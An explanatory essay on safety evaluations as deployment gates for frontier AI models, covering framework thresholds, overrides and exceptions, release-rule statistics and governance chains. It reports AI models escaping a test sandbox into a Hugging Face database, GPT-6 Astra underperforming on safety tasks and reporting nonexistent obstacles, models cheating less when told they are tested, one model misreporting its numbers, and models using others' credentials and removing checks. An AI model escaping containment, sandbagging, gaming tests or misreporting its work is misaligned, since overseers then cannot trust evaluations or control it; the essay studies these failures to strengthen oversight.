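# Safety evaluations as deployment gates: who can override them, how overrides are recorded, and whether exceptions become routine

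## What a deployment gate is and how a release decision runs

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, run safety evaluations on each new model before releasing it. Some evaluations measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Others measure how well the model's safeguards hold up under attack. A deployment gate is a checkpoint before a model is put into use, which the model may pass only if it meets stated conditions, including conditions on its evaluation results. The developer sets out these conditions in a safety framework, a published policy that links evaluation results to required safeguards and to the release decision. A threshold is the result or capability level at which a requirement applies or a release stops.

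Employees choose what to test and judge what the results mean, and an executive usually makes the final decision. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026, so the same firm often writes the rule, runs the test and earns money from the release. At several points in the process, someone with authority can override the rule or the reviewers, either to release a model or to block it.

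### From checkpoint to decision

Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Each copy, or checkpoint, has its own weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The choice of which checkpoint to test matters because a test result strictly applies only to the weights tested, and developers often continue training afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a personal proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an outside auditor before the testing period starts, so that any later substitution can be detected. It also treats the required similarity between the tested checkpoint and the deployed one as adjustable.

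Few developers can run the full set of tests on every checkpoint, so they usually start with a less demanding screen. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reserved comprehensive assessment for models "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it (Anthropic, 2024). That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar refinements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order the full assessment at their discretion.

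In the full assessment, Anthropic's staff had to identify the ways an attacker might use the model, test for the abilities the attacker would need, and show that they had tried hard enough to draw those abilities out. They also had to forecast whether further refinement would change the result before the next assessment. On paper, if the staff could not make a convincing case that the model fell short of the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

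*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability thresholds that trigger safeguard requirements. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's staff report the capability findings and the safeguards separately. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and recommends approval, further testing or stronger safeguards to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

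A release decision can limit who gets access to a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it planned to offer the configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group, according to the system card (the public report that accompanies a model) quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. Testing can also lead developers to change a model. While testing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) less well than before, and it adjusted the boundaries of what they refuse. In thezvi's reading, this restored only part of the lost resistance.

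### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its protections, so testers remove them. Anthropic's 2024 policy required this, on the assumption that jailbreaks and theft of the weights are both possible. One of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2, for example, measured whether the model could reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. A model that does this well could speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI used this test and four others to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol had not. thezvi doubts that the five tests are enough on their own, but accepts them in combination with what staff learn from using the model.

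In a safeguard evaluation, testers attack a model's protections while they are switched on. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, and pays outsiders through bug bounties to find jailbreaks that get past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find such jailbreaks and compared with the bounties it ran between April and September 2026. The goal was for the automated attacker to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters together, and in October Anthropic marked the goal as complete by its own assessment. This kind of evaluation measures how hard a person must work to get dangerous knowledge out of the model, not how much the model knows about biology.

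A high score on a capability evaluation seldom stops a release by itself, but it raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that the model needed stronger safeguards, but it did not rule out release. A weak safeguard result is a more direct obstacle, because it means that the model has a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards.

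### Meeting, overriding, excepting, changing

A model can get through a gate in four ways, which outsiders and sometimes insiders confuse. To see the differences, suppose a framework requires outside testers to spend two weeks attacking the safeguards of any model above the biology threshold, and the model passes only if they find no general jailbreak. The testers find one on the ninth day.

The developer repairs the classifier, and the testers attack for another two weeks without success, so the model now meets the requirement.

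Suppose the reviewers are still uneasy after that clean second round, perhaps because the repair looks narrow, and they advise the company to wait. The chief executive releases the model anyway. This is an override, a decision by an authorised person against the recommendation. Every requirement has been met, and if reviewers only advise under the framework, the chief executive has broken no rule. Overrides can also favour caution. OpenAI's original scheme of December 2023 gave the board of directors a veto over the leadership's decisions, as MediaNama reported in *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). A board that used this veto to block a release the leadership had approved would also be overriding a decision.

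An exception, or waiver, is written permission, limited in scope and time, to proceed without meeting a requirement. For example, if the jailbreak from the ninth day still works, the company might let forty vetted laboratories use the model for thirty days, on condition that a staff member reads every conversation the classifier flags. This review is a compensating control, a substitute for the protection that failed. The requirement stays in force, and the record shows that the model did not meet it.

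The company can also edit the framework so that one week of testing is enough. The model that failed on the ninth day now passes, as will later models with the same weakness. Of the four routes, this one leaves the least trace in the file on any single model, because the file will show that the model met the requirement. Developers also have legitimate reasons to revise their frameworks. The 2025 update to OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms that the risk landscape has changed, announces the adjustment and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached thresholds first outlined there, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,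 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The invented case is easier to assess than real ones because a third party could check "no general jailbreak in two weeks" but not a standard like "sufficiently minimize". Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination of whether the safeguards met the standard, and they also decided on deployment. When the standard is a matter of judgement, decision-makers who want to release a model have little need for an exception, because they can conclude that the model meets the requirement. An observer who counts only formal exceptions would not see these cases.

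### From release gates to gates inside the company

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The later text centers on safety levels, with stricter safeguards required as a model's capabilities rise. OpenAI (2023) published its Preparedness Framework (Beta) that December, under which it scored each model from low to critical, before and after protective measures. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after those measures, and could continue developing only those at "high" or below. It described its estimates of the levels as speculative. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their stated thresholds.

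The early frameworks also covered some decisions before release, as OpenAI's rule on further development shows, but most of their procedure led up to the release. That had changed by late 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into three stages. In research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, customers get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and at each stage its staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

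A model gains access to much more at the first transition, when it is deployed internally. Employees can then let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's account of the same post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The sandbox therefore protects less, and OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI requires the safety review but says only that the resulting determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group.

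Events in July 2026 explain much of the shift. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models running without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and models. One of the models was unreleased. A gate that applied only before public release would not have been triggered, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out at the time. The article also described a slower danger: a model that writes code for its developer's research could corrupt the experiments on which later safety decisions rest, without anyone noticing. Keeping a model in-house therefore does not guarantee safety, as Anthropic told the news site Axios, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

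Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on a review process before internal deployment. In November the company announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January so that it could first meet a higher safety and security standard, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. How far such steps bind the company is disputed. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

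### Why allow discretion

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points to the lack of stable scientific consensus in this fast-changing field. Criteria that a developer fixed in advance may therefore be wrong by the time a model is evaluated against them, which is a reason to allow some discretion at the gate. A gate with no discretion would be simpler to run and far easier to audit, and it would fit the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria before judging each risk against them.

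The tests are also imperfect, and can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI concedes that developers work from proxies because nobody can put a model into every situation it might encounter. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found that models that reason a good deal about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. A rigid pass mark on that test could hold back a model that would have behaved acceptably. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so it was useful for ranking them. It was less reliable for predicting how often a particular model would misbehave, and a fixed pass mark depends on that prediction.

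Evaluations can also miss failures that should stop a release. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations based on what it had seen, and added monitoring before restoring limited use. If the original test results had been treated as final, the model would have stayed in use.

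Sometimes test results conflict, and someone has to decide which to believe because a rule cannot settle it. On biological risk, OpenAI's own higher-level tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed slight declines in some areas and small gains in others. Sequitur Research, an outside firm, found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside firm, found mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model underperformed because it detected that it was being tested. If he is right, the low scores deserve little weight.

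The remaining argument concerns emergencies. OpenAI's 2023 framework already made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for maintaining a fast-track process for them. annawang's proposal describes a case in which a model is causing harm in the world and its developer has a repaired version that might stop the harm but has not finished the waiting period. The auditor could then permit the release of one named checkpoint for that incident only, and a standards body would later confirm or revoke the permission.

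The July failures are a reason to give someone authority to stop a model that has passed its tests, and a framework could grant that authority without letting anyone release a model that has failed. Of these arguments, only the false alarm and the emergency support discretion to release a failed model, and companies have a financial incentive to use that discretion. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. Under those conditions, an executive has a standing reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

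## Turning evaluation results into a release rule

If a release rule leaves a result ambiguous, an executive can read it as a pass. Developers can make this less likely by writing the rule as a function before testing starts. The function takes the evaluation results and returns pass, manual review or block, so two people who apply it to the same results reach the same verdict. Anyone who wants a different outcome then has to overrule the verdict openly.

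### A gate written as a function

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, October 2026) describes a gate of this kind that an IT consulting firm uses on its clients' systems. Those systems answer questions by finding passages in a company's documents and having a language model write an answer from them. The risks are commercial, such as leaked personal data and invented facts, and are far milder than those that frontier frameworks address, but the decision function could be used for either kind of risk.

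Each case in a test set is a question for the system. Several metrics score every answer, and staff set each metric to one of three modes before the run. If an answer fails an "observe" metric, the failure appears in the report but has no other effect. If it fails a "review" metric, a consultant has to look at the case, and if it fails a "block" metric, the gate blocks the case. Critical failures on a fixed list, including leaked personal data or secrets, forbidden phrases and missing source passages, also block the case, whatever mode staff have chosen. Setting the leak detector to "observe", by mistake or to get a release through, therefore does not disable the block.

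One blocked case blocks the whole version. If no case is blocked, a single case that needs review or that the metrics could not evaluate sends the version to manual review, so missing evidence can never produce a pass. This rule would be unworkable with unreliable metrics. If each of 200 cases independently had a 0.5% chance of being blocked by mistake, the gate would block a sound version about 63% of the time. The firm reserves the block mode for critical violations, and this risk is a good reason to do so.

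A separate statistical component compares the new version with the current one. It first assumes that all pass rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely, then updates this assumption with the results in each category of cases. From this it calculates the regression risk, $\rho = P(p_B < p_A - \delta)$, which is the probability that the new version's true pass rate, $p_B$, is lower than the current version's, $p_A$, by more than a margin $\delta$ (three percentage points by default). The component blocks the new version if $\rho$ is at least 0.8 and flags it for manual review if $\rho$ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8. A good result here cannot lift a block triggered by a single case.

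### How well the AGO gate performed

Some of the metrics depend on a language model that acts as a judge, so Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on 1,200 examples from a public benchmark. The judges had to distinguish faithful answers, which kept to their sources, from unfaithful ones. The researchers measured the chance that a judge scores a random faithful answer above a random unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap model, reached 0.603 and GPT-4o reached 0.783. GPT-4.1 nano's weakness was not visible in its output, which was well formed and gave plausible explanations. Even GPT-4o ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on its best dataset. The gate therefore keeps a judge's metric out of block mode until the judge has agreed well enough with human labels on cases from the same field, and staff must repeat the check whenever they change the judge.

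To test the statistical component, the researchers simulated pairs of versions, 1,000 times for each setting. The new version was five points worse than the current one, the same, or five points better. They compared AGO with a naive rule that passes any new version whose observed pass rate is at most three points below the current one's. With 200 cases, the naive rule passed 29.3% of the worse versions, while AGO's stricter setting, which sends a version to review when $\rho$ is 0.4 or higher, passed 22.2%. With 20 cases, the figures were 41.8% and 33.0%. The stricter setting also raised more false alarms, holding back 23.8% of unchanged versions with 200 cases and 48.6% with 20.

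AGO's default setting did little or no better than the naive rule, passing 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions depending on the number of cases. Both settings used the same statistics, so the other setting's gain over the default came from sending more versions to human reviewers. The simulation covered only the comparison between versions. Neither test shows how the modes and the critical list perform in practice, or how often the firm's reviewers let a version through.

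### When the result is a judgement about capability

Frontier frameworks have no comparable function for their most important decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also defines a lower set, called Tracked Capability Levels. Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" and set alert thresholds, which can combine test results with expert assessments and other information. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to a capability level and draw up a response. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

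If the staff find that the model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. If it has reached a level for misuse, external release depends on whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. That judgment depends partly on what other public models can already do with few protections, so the model's own results can't settle it. The same model with the same test results could fail in March and pass in April because a competitor had released something similar in between.

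Google's October 2026 findings on Gemini 4 Argon are an example of what such a process produces. In passages that thezvi quotes, Google states that it "cannot rule out" the model, without safeguards, approaching three levels, which concern cyberattacks, biological information and the evasion of human oversight. Google put safeguards in place in response. "Cannot rule out" is a useful trigger for safeguards because it requires weaker evidence than a finding that the model has reached the level, but it doesn't establish whether those safeguards are good enough for release.

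Anthropic makes similar judgements. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons. The next version, Mythos 5.2, had higher results but also stayed below CB-2. Graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

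thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have changed it. The objection is sound. A reader cannot tell whether 30 working days would have been enough, or a feasibility score of 5, and Anthropic's own staff may not know either. A developer could keep room for judgement and still meet the objection by naming, before the test, results that create a presumption that the model has reached the level. Staff who disagreed would have to rebut the presumption in writing.

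### Estimates and upper bounds

A release rule can be ambiguous even when it sets a numerical limit. Suppose a developer limits harmful responses to 2%, and a model gives 3 harmful responses to 300 test prompts. The observed rate is 1%, but another 300 prompts would probably have given a different count, so the true rate could be higher. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9%. The model passes if the developer compares the estimate with the limit and fails if it compares the upper bound. A one-sided 95% upper bound, which some statisticians would prefer here, is about 2.6%, which is also above the limit. A framework that sets a limit of "no more than 2% harmful responses" without specifying the estimate or the bound leaves that choice to whoever reads the result.

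The upper bound is the safer choice, but on a small test it also rejects good models. With 300 prompts, the bound stays below 2% only if the model fails at most once, and a model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a one in five chance of that. The remedy is a larger test. Eight failures in 800 prompts are also 1%, but the upper bound is then just under 2%.

The same arithmetic applies to system cards. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the rate of using files or credentials from outside the sandbox was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the margin of error on 3.1% is about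 ±0.8 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are therefore indistinguishable on this test, while the improvement since Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

A limit on the rate of the most severe failures can hardly be tested. If a model has no failures in 300 prompts, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure. This supports AGO's critical list, under which a single occurrence blocks release. But such a rule is easier to pass when the test is small. A model that fails once in every thousand prompts has a 90% chance of getting through 100 prompts without a failure, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. The rule must therefore also set a minimum number of prompts.

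All these bounds account only for random sampling error. They rely on the prompts being a random sample of the use the limit covers, but testers usually include far more attacks than ordinary users would send.

### The cost of trying again

Now suppose the developer compares the estimate with the limit, so a model passes with at most 6 failures in 300. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would fail about 9 times on average, but by luck it would fail 6 times or fewer in 20.3% of tests. If the developer tests it four times independently and keeps the best result, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.797^4$, or about 60%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a rerun after a suspected fault, a new set of prompts or a slightly different checkpoint each gives the model another chance to pass.

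The table shows how this changes if the developer allows fewer failures.

| Failures allowed in 300 prompts | Model with a 1% true rate passes on one try | Model with a 3% true rate passes on one try | Model with a 3% true rate passes at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 82% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If the model has not changed between tests, the simplest correction is to pool the results from all of them. Four tests give 1,200 prompts and a limit of 24 failures, and the model with a 3% failure rate then passes only about 2% of the time. With pooling, extra testing makes the decision more accurate.

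If the developer has repaired the model between tests, pooling the results would be unfair because the old failures no longer reflect how the model behaves. The developer can instead set the maximum number of tries in advance and lower the failure limit for each. With four tries, a limit of 4 failures keeps the overall chance of passing by luck at 19%, about the same as for a single try under the original limit. A developer who finds 19% too high can apply the upper bound and allow one failure, but must then reject many good models or run larger tests. Each try also needs new prompts, because a developer can train a model to handle the prompts it failed without making it safer on others.

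Any correction for retries requires an accurate count of attempts, including abandoned ones. Some reruns are legitimate. Zeloni and colleagues stopped their first full test of the judges after finding duplicate identifiers in the data, discarded the partial results and reported doing so. But their gate has no correction for retries. By default, it assesses each version only on that version's own run, to keep hidden assumptions out of the record, so a version that follows five failures is assessed as if it were the first.

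### Safety margins and weak elicitation

A margin allows for what may happen between one assessment and the next. Google sets its alert thresholds to go off before a model reaches a critical level, and calls the distance a safety buffer. Suppose the critical level is 60 points on some test, scores rise by 3 points a month, the next assessment is four months away, and the measurement can be wrong by 5 points. The alert threshold should then be 43 points (60 − 12 − 5). If scores start to rise by 6 points a month, the developer has to lower the threshold to 31 or test more often. Google allows for both responses, and also lets its staff update the alert threshold when a model has crossed it but remains far from the critical level.

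Developers can build a margin into safeguards too. Fable 5.1 had stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider margin for its classifiers and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. With Fable 5.2, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing and described the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers and weren't needed for safety.

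A margin should also cover weak elicitation, the failure of testers to draw out everything a model can do. A capability score shows what the testers obtained, and a determined attacker may obtain more. Confidence intervals don't include this error. Google tries to reduce it by giving models extra computing power and scaffolding (software that lets them use tools and work in steps), but accepts that outsiders may put in much more effort than its testers. The exception is AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does, so it also uses evidence of how much its models speed up its own work.

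A model may make evaluation results less reliable by performing differently depending on how a task is framed. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a test in which OpenAI's researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The cause is unclear. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, sees no evidence of strategy and suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse them outright. The size of the gap matters more for a gate than the motive, because with a capability threshold of 13%, the framing would determine whether the model crossed it.

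Developers can therefore test a dangerous capability under several framings and use the highest score. A rule on retries has to distinguish these tests from safeguard tests, because extra attempts to find a dangerous capability make the gate stricter, while extra attempts to pass a safeguard test make it more lenient.

### Models that recognise the test

Newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's reviewers scored transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to system card figures cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI observed more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2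 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi. A research lab found that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

A gatekeeper cannot work out from these percentages how to adjust a result. cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. In other tests, the direction has varied.

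An evaluation can make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it knows it is being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a gap this large would matter. Under a limit of 20%, adding the line would change Fable 5.2's result from a fail to a pass.

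OpenAI's researchers found a difference in the opposite direction. Six models heeded warnings more often in real use than in tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they believed it was testing their resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which telling models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed the results a great deal. This is compatible with peralice's result, since the added line also said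 that behaviour was being tested.

In Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini acted unethically less often when it thought a scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a role-play. The researchers do not claim to have proved cause and effect, but they conclude that such tests often fail to give even an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. A developer therefore cannot treat a test result as a worst case or correct it by subtracting a standard amount.

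AGO's treatment of unproven judges suggests a better approach. A developer could run each behavioural test both with and without a statement of its purpose, and keep the test in review mode if the two results fall on opposite sides of the limit. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 would then go to manual review, whichever version the developer had planned to report. The developer could let a test pass or block a model once its results have matched the model's behaviour in real use. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between test results and real use, although for a new model the first such evidence can come only from internal use.

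### Warnings that no metric captures

People sometimes notice a problem before any metric shows it. OpenAI's researchers discovered GPT-6 Astra's underperformance when they noticed the model adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The company's automated monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment. The researchers built the test that produced the 10% and 16% figures only afterwards. Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o even though some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

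Close reading can also keep a reviewer from wrongly dismissing a result. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code.

A rule that accepts only scores cannot take such observations into account. To include them, the AGO function would need to accept a written concern from a tester and treat it as a failed metric in review mode. The concern could not block a release by itself, but the model could not pass automatically until someone answered it. Developers can later turn the concern into a metric. OpenAI does this with findings from its auditor agents, AI systems that search for misbehaviour by changing the tasks and environments they give a model. These agents have found models using other people's credentials,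 removing checks that blocked them and inventing replacement records. When a finding exposes a gap in the standard tests, OpenAI's staff verify the finding and write a new test.

### Matching the tested model to the shipped one

The released model often differs from the one that was tested. According to thezvi, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This difference makes a capability evaluation more cautious, because if the stronger model stays below a threshold, the weaker one probably does too. But testing the early version doesn't establish how well the released version's safeguards work or how likely it is to misbehave, because further training can improve or worsen both.

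Matching the weights is also not enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A hash of the weights would be identical for both products and would not reveal that someone had loosened a classifier or replaced the older model.

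The developer therefore has to fingerprint the whole configuration, including the weights, the model's standing instructions, the classifiers and their cut-offs, the tools the model can use and any models that stand in for it. AGO stores hashed copies of the test set and the gate's settings with every run so that an auditor can reproduce the result. A developer could file a similar list when testing ends and have an outsider compare it with the live service on release day.

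Almost any late change, even a harmless one, will alter the fingerprint, so the developer has to decide whether the change is large enough to require new tests. Google repeats its full capability assessment for a later version only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. To find out, its staff look at general benchmarks and may run lighter versions of the early warning tests. Short tests can easily miss a moderate decline. Even with 200 cases for each comparison, the strict setting in the AGO simulation passed more than a fifth of the versions that were five points worse.

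## Deciding who can approve, block or overrule a release

Someone has to decide whether a late change needs new tests and whether the safeguards on the final version are good enough. Frontier developers usually split this work among staff who run the evaluations, reviewers who may turn the results into a recommendation, and an executive who then approves or rejects the release. At some companies, a board can reverse the executive's decision, but it can only stop a release if it is told beforehand.

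### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a process that starts with staff running automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous capability level. The staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which did much of this evaluation, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). On that account, the evaluators work under a safety executive rather than a product head.

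The Safety Advisory Group has more power at the start of the process than at the end. It has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and it can demand deeper research, such as a laboratory study by outsiders. If it concludes that a model is below the High threshold, it can recommend no further action, and nobody then has to show the safeguards are adequate. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

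OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and so can settle its recommendation over the other members' objections. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but does not promise to record dissent among its members.

The recommendation then goes to leadership, which makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This stops reviewers from blocking a release by never finishing their review. But OpenAI sets no conditions on this power, such as an emergency or a missed deadline, so the chief executive could also use it when the group is working at a normal pace.

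If the group finds a model's safeguards inadequate, OpenAI's chief executive can still conclude that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk and release the model. This overrides the group without requiring an exception to OpenAI's rule.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that covers legal duties in California and the European Union, is somewhat firmer. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections that reduce the risk. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who decides, so the chief executive still judges what is acceptable.

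The board of directors sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee itself could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework published two months later says the board can reverse decisions but doesn't mention the committee's power to delay, although the committee may still have it. The directors of OpenAI Ireland also oversee the risk for European purposes.

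The weak point is that OpenAI gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't commit its leadership to telling the committee before releasing a model against the advisory group's recommendation. The board could have a hosted model taken offline afterwards, but people might already have misused it. If OpenAI had published the weights, reversing the decision would achieve very little.

OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, so an employee who asks could notice that a release contradicted the advice. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for the decision. It doesn't explicitly promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders may see the reasons for a release without learning that the group opposed it.

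This chain may change once OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework, a revision it announced in August 2026. No replacement appears to have come out by late November, so the April 2025 version still seems to be in force, though practice may already differ from it. Under that version the advisory group reviews every deployment in scope, but in its 18 November post OpenAI writes that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The looser wording might cover only minor steps outside the framework, or it might mean that consulting the group has become optional. The rewritten framework should clarify which reading is correct.

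### Anthropic's two approvers and its trust

Anthropic divides the decision between two people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes the process under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. Staff sent their reports on capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The two could ask staff and outside experts for feedback, but no standing committee advised them.

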